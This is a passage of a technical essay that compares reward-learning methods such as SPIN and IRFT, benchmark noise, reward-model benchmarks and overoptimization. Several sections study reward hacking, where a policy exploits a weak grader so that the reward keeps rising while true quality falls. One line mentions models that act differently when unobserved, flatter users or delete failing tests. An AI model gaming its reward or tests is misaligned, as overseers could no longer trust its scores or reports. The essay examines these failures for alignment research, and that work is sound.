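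$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{1.44^2+1.73^2+1.18^2+1.35^2+0.38^2+0.41^2}\approx 0.49$$

One average therefore has a standard error of about half a point (0.49). If two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be 0.49 × √2, or 0.69. But both models answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises both averages. If only 10% of answers switch between right and wrong from one model to the other, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.32. The exact figure depends on the individual answers, which neither paper gives. Using two standard errors as the threshold, I'd call a difference above 1.4 points real, one below 0.65 indistinguishable from noise, and anything in between undecided.

 

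This covers only chance variation in which questions were chosen. Retraining the same model with a different random seed would also change the scores, and neither team reports leaderboard scores from repeated training runs.

### Which gains are larger than the noise

The headline gain of Li and colleagues, 1.55 points for their 7-billion-parameter model, passes, though not by much. Most of it doesn't depend on their own refinement, however, which is to have the model write fresh responses more often than SPIN does. With equal amounts of training, the averages were:

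| Passes through the data | SPIN (fresh responses every two passes) | IRFT, five times per two passes | IRFT, eight times per two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.32% | 60.71% | 59.85% |
| 4 | 61.02% | 61.03% | 60.25% |

The best version of IRFT leads SPIN by 0.39 points after two passes and by 0.01 after four, both within the noise. The version with eight refreshes trails SPIN both times. Li and colleagues also chose the refresh rate by looking at leaderboard scores, which tends to overstate the best version's score because the highest of several noisy results is usually a bit lucky. They write in an appendix that their main aim was a theory that explains why methods like SPIN work, and that they did not expect to beat SPIN by much, which is consistent with these scores.

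The results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model are weaker. Its average was 37.27% at the start, 37.27% after SFT and 37.69% after the best IRFT run. The gain of 0.42 points is too small to count, and two of the six tests were nearly useless for a model this size. On MMLU it scored about 25%, which is what guessing among four options earns, and on GSM8K it never reached 2.5%. HellaSwag, with its 10,042 questions, gives the best evidence of a real change, a rise from 53.55% to 54.77%. (The table also seems to contain a misprint. The six scores for the longest run average 38.02%, but the printed average is 37.57%.)

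In Zeng and colleagues' chat experiment, the average score rose from 60.03% to 61.73% after one iteration of their alternating algorithm and to 62.76% after two. The total gain of 2.7 points is well above the noise, but the second iteration's gain of about one point may or may not be noise.

### Is plain SFT a weak opponent?

Both papers argue that learning a reward gets more out of demonstrations than imitating them does. The natural comparison is with a model given the same extra training in the form of plain SFT, but Li and colleagues' main table for 7-billion-parameter models has no such row. They say more SFT would only harm a model that has already had it, and cite Chen and colleagues, who found that one more pass of SFT lowered their model's average score from 58.14% to 57.23%.

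Later results are less one-sided. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. SFT raised the average from 59.48% to 59.86%, SPIN to 60.13% and IRFT to 60.87%. IRFT's 1.01-point lead over SFT is encouraging but inconclusive.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), which proposes a modified form of SPIN, reports a much better result for SFT. On a set of ten tests, SFT with 200,000 demonstrations raised a Zephyr model's score from 38.56% to 42.01%. SPIN, with 50,000 demonstrations, peaked at 41.14%. With the same number, SFT reached 40.65%, half a point below SPIN's best round. SPIN may therefore make slightly better use of a small dataset, but SFT with the larger dataset scored higher than SPIN did in any round.

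### The same method in four laboratories

SPIN is a useful check on all these numbers because several teams have run it. Chen and colleagues reported the largest gain, from 58.14% to 63.16% over four rounds of self-play. Comparing the teams after two rounds, on the same six tests, gives this:

| Team | Starting average | After two rounds | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 58.14% | 62.12% | +4.0 |
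| Li and colleagues | 59.48% | 61.02% | +1.5 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 59.41% | 59.56% | +0.2 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 60.03% | 59.84% | −0.2 |

The third row comes from *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That team ran ten tests, but the averages here use only the original six. All four teams started from Mistral-7B or a chat model built on it, and all used UltraChat. The spread of about four points is wider than any gap between SPIN and the newer methods in either reward-learning paper. A reader who saw only one of these runs could conclude that SPIN works very well or not at all.

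Part of the spread comes from the starting model. Li and colleagues believe that Chen and colleagues used an early version of Zephyr-7B-SFT, before its training was finished. They ran both versions through the same software, and the early one scored 26.23% on GSM8K while the newer one scored 34.19%. Swapping in the newer version, with no self-play, adds 7.96 points, about two thirds of the 12.21 points that SPIN gained on this test over four rounds. However, the newer version was worse on the other five tests, so its overall average was slightly lower.

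Scores also depend on test settings. In Li and colleagues' main table, the newer Zephyr model gets 74.83% on ARC and 34.07% on TruthfulQA, but in their appendix comparing versions, it gets 58.02% and 40.40%. The ARC score is probably higher in the main table because the test labeled "AI2_Arc" there pools ARC's easy and hard questions, while the appendix uses only the hard ones. Comparisons within the main table are still fair, since every row appears to use the same settings, but its averages should not be compared with those of the public leaderboard or of Zeng and colleagues.

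### What the averages are made of

An average hides which tests moved. The changes from start to finish, in percentage points, were:

| Test | SPIN, four rounds (Chen and colleagues) | IRFT, best 7B run (Li and colleagues) | Alternating algorithm, two iterations (Zeng and colleagues) | SPIN, two rounds (Zeng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +5.46 | +1.95 | +4.19 | +4.87 |
| TruthfulQA | +11.17 | +2.77 | +10.38 | +10.41 |
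| Winogrande | −0.47 | +1.34 | +0.80 | −0.23 |
| GSM8K | +12.21 | +2.42 | +1.36 | −15.09 |
| HellaSwag | +2.69 | +1.96 | +1.33 | +1.88 |
| MMLU | −0.93 | −1.14 | −1.62 | −2.98 |
| Average | +5.0 | +1.6 | +2.7 | −0.2 |

For the alternating algorithm, the changes in the six test scores add up to 16.44 points. TruthfulQA accounts for 10.38 of them, or 63%, and ARC for another quarter. Without TruthfulQA, the average of the other five tests rises by only 1.2 points. In the LoRA experiment, TruthfulQA similarly accounts for 62% of IRFT's lead over SFT. A defender of these methods could fairly reply that TruthfulQA is the most alignment-like of the six tests because it concerns common falsehoods, and that a gain concentrated there is better news than one concentrated in arithmetic, though the strength of that reply depends on what TruthfulQA measures.

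UltraChat contains disclaimers like the one about current data in the Southampton example, which may partly explain the gain. A model trained to produce such responses may favour cautious statements in general, and on TruthfulQA the cautious option is often the true one. This is a guess, since no team tested it.

Another example from Chen and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to express caution without learning to be honest. The prompt asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration answer includes a disclaimer about lacking the latest data and recommends official statistics. After three rounds of SPIN, the model's answer includes a similar disclaimer, but then cites a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC and gives projected growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the region. The model could not look up a report,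 and a user could easily take the figures as fact.

A third example shows a real improvement. When asked whether two addresses in a short text were the same place, the starting model wrongly answered yes. After the first round, it still answered yes and added an invented history of the building. After the second round, it correctly answered no. A few examples can't show which kind of change is more common, but TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format would not detect the invented report.

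MMLU scores fell in all four columns. The drops are small, but the test is large enough that most are probably real. Li and colleagues argue that a learned reward preserves a model's knowledge from before fine-tuning. Their LoRA results, where MMLU fell by 1.15 points with SFT and by 1.20 with IRFT, don't support this, at least for exam knowledge. The results of Chen and colleagues are more favourable to the argument, since MMLU fell by 0.93 points after four rounds of SPIN and by 3.03 after one more pass of SFT.

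### A steady average and a broken chat model

The last column of the table is the most awkward result for anyone who reads the leaderboard as a measure of alignment. After two rounds of SPIN, the model of Zeng and colleagues had the highest TruthfulQA score in their table, 53.37%, just ahead of the alternating algorithm's 53.34%. Its average had barely moved. But on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades written conversations out of ten, it had collapsed:

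| Model | First turn | Second turn | MT-Bench average | Leaderboard average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 | 60.03% |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 59.84% |
| Alternating algorithm, two iterations | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 | 62.76% |

The likely reason is that GSM8K is the only leaderboard test that requires the model to write. On the other five, a model can still rank the listed options sensibly after it has lost the ability to write coherently. The GSM8K score fell from 39.88% to 24.79%, but gains on TruthfulQA, ARC and HellaSwag cancelled that loss in the average.

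Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for SPIN's instability. Once the model's own responses are identical to the demonstrations, the gap between their rewards is zero whatever the model's parameters are, so the objective no longer constrains the parameters. They also found that the gap can widen while both rewards fall, as long as the reward for the model's own responses falls faster. Training then makes the demonstrations less likely too.

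Another weakness is that the reward measures how much training changes a response's probability, while what a model writes depends on the probability itself. Suppose training doubles the probability of a demonstration from 0.001 to 0.002 and halves that of the model's own response from 0.1 to 0.05. The demonstration then has the higher reward, but the model is still 25 times more likely to write its own response. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, nearly half of the samples had this kind of mismatch, with a higher reward but a lower probability.

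Either fault could have contributed to the collapse, but neither rerun produced one as severe. When Wang and colleagues ran SPIN, its average over ten tests peaked at 49.33% in the third round and fell to 48.57% by the fifth. Chen and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores rose in every round they tested, from 5.94 to 6.78. The collapse may therefore be due to the particular settings Zeng and colleagues used, and their second round is a poor benchmark for SPIN as a method. Their first round is a fairer benchmark, and it scored 6.16 on MT-Bench, against 6.33 for the first iteration of the alternating algorithm. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about three points, an average of 160 grades has a standard error of roughly 0.24, so the 0.17-point lead could easily be luck, unlike the rise from 5.37 to 6.60.

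A model's average score can also fall while it gets better at following instructions. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* includes IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions. Between SPIN's third and fifth rounds, the IFEval score rose from 14.46% to 22.88%, while the ten-test average fell from 41.14% to 40.62% because scores fell on knowledge tests such as MMLU.

### A better reward model that guesses on safety

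Zeng and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, where guessing earns 50%:

| Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.29% | 50.11% | 62.15% | 74.08% | 55.91% |
| SPIN, two rounds (implicit) | 22.35% | 52.08% | 52.04% | 29.09% | 38.89% |
| Alternating algorithm, one iteration | 83.38% | 58.55% | 50.16% | 81.70% | 68.45% |
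| Alternating algorithm, two iterations | 79.61% | 62.72% | 48.92% | 87.88% | 69.78% |

The average rose substantially, by almost 14 points, without any human preference labels. Chat accounts for about three quarters of the gain, partly because the starting model scored below chance there. Safety fell from 62.15% to 48.92%. With 740 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the final Safety score is slightly below chance but statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Zeng and colleagues describe the overall improvement but don't discuss the drop in Safety.

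Because 490 of the 740 Safety prompts call for avoiding harm, a reward that always preferred the refusal would score 66% without being able to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. The starting model's 62% may reflect a similar leaning toward refusals, since nobody had trained it as a judge. It is therefore safer to conclude from the fall that the trained reward shows no overall skill at these choices than that it lost a skill.

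UltraChat may be the cause. It is a collection of ordinary, helpful dialogues, and if it contains few refusals of dangerous requests, comparing its demonstrations with model responses gives the reward almost no information about when to refuse. Because the demonstrations nearly always comply, training on them might even make the reward favour compliance. This is an inference, and separate scores for the two kinds of Safety prompt would help to test it. A reward that favours compliance would do badly on the 490 prompts that call for refusal and well on the 250 harmless ones.

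Li and colleagues ran a smaller check of this kind on their LoRA models. They measured how often each model's implicit reward was higher for the better response in UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs that GPT-4 had graded and none of the models had trained on. The rate was 42.6% for SFT, 42.8% for SPIN and 55.6% for IRFT. IRFT's lead is much clearer here than on the leaderboard, though 55.6% is still not far above guessing. SPIN had a higher leaderboard average than SFT but almost the same rate on this check.

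### The experiments closest to alignment

To test their explicit-reward method, RFT, on helpfulness and harmlessness, Li and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B by ordinary SFT on the 160,000 preferred responses in Anthropic-HH. Then they used Beaver, a public reward model with 7 billion parameters, to pick the 10,000 highest-scoring responses. They trained one copy of the model on these by SFT and another by RFT, and had Beaver score both copies' responses to new prompts. The RFT copy had the higher average score, and its response scored higher more often than the SFT copy's.

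Beaver both selected the 10,000 training examples and scored the resulting models. Any quirk in its scoring, such as higher scores for a certain tone, would be over-represented in the examples, and a method that learned the quirk more thoroughly would score higher. The comparison is still informative, because SFT used the same examples and scored lower. But it shows that RFT is better at learning to produce what Beaver scores highly, and how far that matches what people prefer depends on Beaver. A different reward model, or a few hundred human ratings, would have given a more independent evaluation.

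The summarisation experiment of Zeng and colleagues has better checks. GPT-4o compared the 1-billion-parameter student's summaries of unseen posts with those of its 6.9-billion-parameter teacher. The student won 24% of comparisons after SFT and 33% after the alternating algorithm, where 50% would mean it had matched its teacher. The paper doesn't give the number of comparisons, but about 190 for each version of the student would put a nine-point rise outside the usual margin of error.

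They also tested the learned reward on pairs of summaries that people had compared. Its accuracy rose from one iteration to the next, which is the most direct evidence in either paper that a reward learned from demonstrations can track human judgement. A third measure, the score from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, also rose, but it is less independent because that reward model and the teacher come from the same earlier project. The teacher had probably learned to score well on that model or a closely related one.

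The experiment shows that a learned reward passes on more of the teacher's quality than SFT does, for a narrow task where a good summary is fairly easy to recognise. It doesn't show that alignment can do without human preference labels, because the teacher had learned from them.

### What neither paper tested

Neither team asked people to rate the finished models' outputs. Neither tested how the models behave when they have no reason to expect a check, or whether they are sycophantic or take shortcuts such as deleting a failing test during a longer task. Li and colleagues report helpfulness and harmlessness as a single Beaver score, so that score could rise even if one of the two got worse.

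The largest gap in the evidence is whether the chat model trained by Zeng and colleagues became less safe. They trained it against a reward that did no better than chance on Safety, then tested it on exam questions and MT-Bench, which largely leaves safety out. The model may well refuse dangerous requests as often as it did before, since the KL penalty keeps it near the starting model, but it may also have become more compliant. Testing it on a few hundred harmful and harmless requests before and after training would have provided early evidence of any change.

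## Whether a better score on a reward benchmark gives a better model

The reward model of Zeng and colleagues gained almost 14 points on RewardBench. That gain matters to users only if a reward model that ranks a fixed set of responses more accurately also produces a better language model. Several teams have tested this by using each of several reward models with different benchmark scores to improve the same language model, then comparing the results. Most report the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the improved model, which ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that quality rises in a straight line with the score, 0 means that there is no linear relation, and a negative value means that higher-scoring reward models tend to produce worse language models.

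### How the newer benchmarks work

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions that people asked a chatbot, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original RewardBench.

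| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | Its answer is correct |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that the guidelines say to decline |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
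| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers |

One of the Ties prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the gaps among the correct colours. The second condition matters in training because a reward that scored "red" far above "green" would teach the policy to answer "red" every time.

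The Safety domain has a weakness that the original lacked. As Malik and colleagues describe it, every item has one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward that always scored refusals higher would do very well. The original included 250 harmless prompts to catch this. In one of the new items, the user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response marked correct is a refusal that mentions infections and scarring. Some people would agree with that refusal, but it is clearly not what the user wanted.

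*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for one. The second uses 2,555 problems with checkable answers in general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. For each problem, a language model wrote 32 answers, and software marked each one right or wrong.

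Because all 32 answers come from the same model, a reward model can't succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. Frick and colleagues also left out problems that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. Even the best reward model they tested preferred the correct answer only 69% of the time, and a simple baseline that favours long answers did so 46% of the time.

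### Picking the best of sixteen answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one to show. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models. They had a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat, then scored the tests as if each reward model's pick had been the only answer.

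RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with average test scores (0.87). Scores also matched across related skills, and the Maths domain predicted results in maths and coding especially well. The benchmark is therefore very useful to someone choosing a reward model for picking answers.

The result depends on the language model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but most of the 16 answers these models gave were already correct, so choosing a good answer was hardly better than choosing one at random. With these models, even the scores on different tests stopped correlating.

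### Training on the reward

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and averaged its scores on nine general tests. Its average before this training was 54.1. A version that its developers had trained with DPO, on much the same preference data, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
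|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A reward model's lineage is the series of language models it was trained from. The three reward models in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and the Tulu policy were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, but this difference was enough to remove most of the benefit. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at picking among 16 answers, but using it to train the policy raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

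Among the nine well-matched reward models, the benchmark score made no visible difference to how well the trained policy scored. A reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Malik and colleagues conclude that a decent benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

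In the published scores, the correlation also depends heavily on which models are included. It is about 0.72 across all 17 models but about −0.72 without the three that learned from reversed preferences. The positive correlation arises entirely because the benchmark distinguishes broken rewards from working ones. The negative correlation comes from the mismatched reward models, which had high benchmark scores but gave poor results.

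### What human voters preferred

Frick and colleagues went beyond general tests by having people judge the trained models. They picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled 16 responses from Llama to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The response it scored highest became the preferred one in a pair, and the rejected one was drawn at random from its ranking. They gave the nine copies identical DPO training and put them on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days without knowing which model was which.

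| Reward model used in training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The best model scored 38 points above the starting model, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two on the usual scale for such ratings, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, including the largest, which has 340 billion parameters.

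The simplest measure, the share of PPE's human votes that a reward model agreed with, predicted these scores best. Its correlation with the Arena score was 0.77, rising to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues looked mainly at each reward model's weakest category of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training, so a reward has to be sound in every area. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots in the right order had almost no correlation with the Arena score.

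Among these nine reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce models that voters liked less. This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses a reward model from the top of that leaderboard. But all nine came from the upper end, so the result doesn't show whether the benchmark can identify worse reward models. Malik and colleagues' results look similar at the upper end, and there the benchmark still identified the bad reward models at the bottom. Malik and colleagues also suspect that some developers tuned their models to the original benchmark, since scores on the old and new versions agree less closely for other teams' reward models than for their own.

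The 0.77 correlation is also uncertain, because with nine models, a true correlation anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95 could easily produce it. The votes in the benchmark and the votes on the trained models both came from Chatbot Arena, so part of the correlation may reflect the tastes of that site's visitors. Four members of the PPE team had also helped build the Athene models, which came first and second.

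### Agreement and spread

Why would an accurate reward be a poor teacher? A formula from Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, helps here. They assume that a short stretch of reinforcement learning changes the probability of each response in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the average for that prompt. The resulting gain in true quality is then a covariance, which splits into three factors:

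$$\Delta J\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\rho_x\;\sigma_x(r)\;\sigma_x(r^*)\big]$$

Here *r* is the reward used in training, *r\** is true quality, and η is the step size. For each prompt, ρ is the correlation between reward and quality, and each σ is a standard deviation (how widely the values spread). All three factors are measured on the current policy's responses. A benchmark's accuracy is a rough guide to ρ, measured on other models' responses, and it contains no information about the spread of the reward.

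Suppose a policy gives three responses a probability of one third each:

| Response | True quality | Flat reward | Spread-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

The flat reward ranks all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. The spread-out reward ranks only two correctly, because it puts C above B when B is the better response. The flat reward also has the higher correlation with quality, 1 compared with 0.76, but its standard deviation is only 0.016, compared with 0.43 for the spread-out reward. With η = 0.3, one step on the flat reward raises average quality from 0.500 to 0.502, while one step on the spread-out reward raises it to 0.540, a gain 20 times as large. The ranking error makes B's probability drop further than C's, to 0.29 compared with 0.31. Most of the gain comes from A, which the spread-out reward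 correctly rates well above the other two.

Multiplying the flat reward by 25 would solve the problem in this small example. It wouldn't help with a reward whose scores already span the full range, but only because of responses the policy almost never writes. For example, if a reward gives gibberish −1 and every sensible answer about 0.5, its overall spread is large, but a policy that writes only sensible answers has almost nothing to learn from it.

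Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt, which is σ(*r*)² in the formula above. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

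where π₀ is the policy at the start. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward itself, however accurate the reward is. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every comparison wrong, provided that the inaccurate one gives a high score to a single very good response.

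The experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. Five reward models trained on ArmoRM's judgements got between 59% and 66% of comparisons right on the policy's own responses. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, which kept its accuracy at 100% but cut its variance to between a sixth and a third of the others'. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in true quality was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy, and highest, at 0.94, for an average of the two. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the five imperfect reward models improved true quality more than training on ArmoRM's original scores.

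The negative figure for accuracy is largely due to the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow. They note that the relation varies with the set of reward models, and that accuracy matters more as training continues, because an inaccurate reward eventually stops helping. In another experiment, with public reward models, the model with the highest variance for every policy scored only 65.4 on RewardBench. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but true quality did not rise correspondingly.

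Variance also depends on the policy. If a reward distinguishes between responses that one model writes often but another almost never writes, it will train only the first model well. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model is best for every policy, and their experiments support this. This may partly explain why lineage mattered so much in the results of Malik and colleagues, who also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built from. Neither team tested the connection directly.

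The same reasoning explains why accuracy did better in the other set-ups. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it. In the DPO training of Frick and colleagues, each reward model only had to rank the responses, so closely spaced scores would have worked as well as widely spaced ones.

### How the gains run out

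The formula describes a short stretch of training. Over a longer run, the policy's responses change, and a reward that tracked true quality at the start may stop tracking it. Overoptimization is training so hard on an imperfect reward that true quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the classic curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model played the part of human judgement and labelled the data for smaller proxy models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

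$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α describes how useful the proxy is at first and β how quickly its errors take over. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at *d* = 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20, and the gain there is 1.8. At a divergence of 64 the gain has shrunk to about 1.3, and by 148 it has gone completely. The proxy reward would normally be rising all the way, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

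Best-of-N sampling causes much less divergence, at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000. This is probably another reason why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-16 results so well. Even so, on PPE's coding problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of samples grew towards 32.

Ye and Benton found the same rise and fall in more recent models. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and another copy of Qwen3-8B graded them, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, as the expert. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. When the writing model was trained on the weaker grader's scores, the expert's score rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. Even at its peak, the improvement was only 8% of what training directly on the expert's scores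 achieved for stories, and 39% for research plans.

Agreement between the grader and the expert also fell during training, and it fell faster for graders that were easier to exploit. In some later rounds, the expert's score dropped even though it still correlated positively with the grader's. A good correlation at the start therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, and even one measured during training can be misleading.

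Ye and Benton recovered between 80% and 100% of the improvement by repeatedly retraining the grader on the expert's written assessments of the latest stories. A grader trained on as much data as the most successful version, but only on the expert's numerical scores, failed within 200 steps of every update. The researchers ran each method only once or twice. The expert was a language model, Claude, so the experiments show how closely a policy can match Claude's judgement, which may differ from a human expert's.

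These curves affect how to read the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, who reported the best checkpoint from several training runs for each reward model. This is a reasonable way to compare what the reward models can achieve, but it leaves out any later decline. Two reward models could tie at their peaks even if performance with one collapsed soon afterwards, and a developer without reliable outside tests might not know when to stop training.

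### Ten reward models with spoiled labels

Comparisons between public reward models mix up differences in size, data and lineage. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences by training ten reward models from the same Llama-3 8B model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the measure of true quality, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. The policy also started from the same Llama model.

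To measure how much an imperfect reward costs, they compared two policies, one trained on the proxy and one trained directly on the "true" reward:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

*J* is the average true reward. If *J* is 2 for the starting policy, 6 for the policy trained on the true reward and 5 for the policy trained on the proxy, the ratio is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 3/4, so training on the proxy achieved three quarters of the possible gain.

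Accuracy on RewardBench's prompts correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, which seems a little harsh, but they also found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy could produce quite different policies. The conditions were also favourable, since the experiments used one model lineage and the same prompts for the accuracy test and the policy, and the reward models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong.

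The correlations for separate skills are less encouraging. The reward model's accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the policy's maths results under best-of-N sampling, but 0.15 under PPO. For safety prompts, the correlation under PPO was 0.53. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO, so a reward model's skill in one area doesn't simply carry over to the policy.

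They also measured accuracy on responses from the model they were training. This didn't consistently help, though the theory of reward variance might seem to favour it. The result doesn't conflict with the lineage effect, which the experiment couldn't have revealed because all their reward models shared the policy's lineage. Using more responses per prompt did help, even with the same total amount of labelling, which supports RewardBench 2's move from two responses to four.

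### The right choice for the wrong reason

Many newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing a response, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives the bulleted list as its reason. A policy trained on such judgements may learn to write lists.

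Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within one point of each other on three benchmarks, including 87.9% and 88.5% on a paired version of RewardBench 2. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

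The reward models differed in the reasons they gave for their choices. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, a set of preferences collected from people, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues defined a stricter score, the share of pairs where both the choice and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with the trained policy's performance, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

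That is a striking gap, but the analysis seems to cover only seven reward models, and one of them is RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. The published scores of the other six allow a check:

| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy, all models | Stricter score, all models | Ordinary accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
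| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The stricter score still does better on all three benchmarks, but most of the gap came from one failure. A developer would want to know about that failure in advance, and ordinary accuracy did not predict it. There is weaker evidence that checking reasons improves prediction among rewards that work.

Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give reasons that match the references. The policy averaged 61.7 with a 14-billion-parameter reward model trained this way, compared with 59.4 with one trained only to choose correctly. Training only for correct choices had improved accuracy but raised the rate of mismatched reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%. As with Ye and Benton's written feedback, information about why a response is good seems to make a reward harder to exploit.

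### Preferences that differ between people

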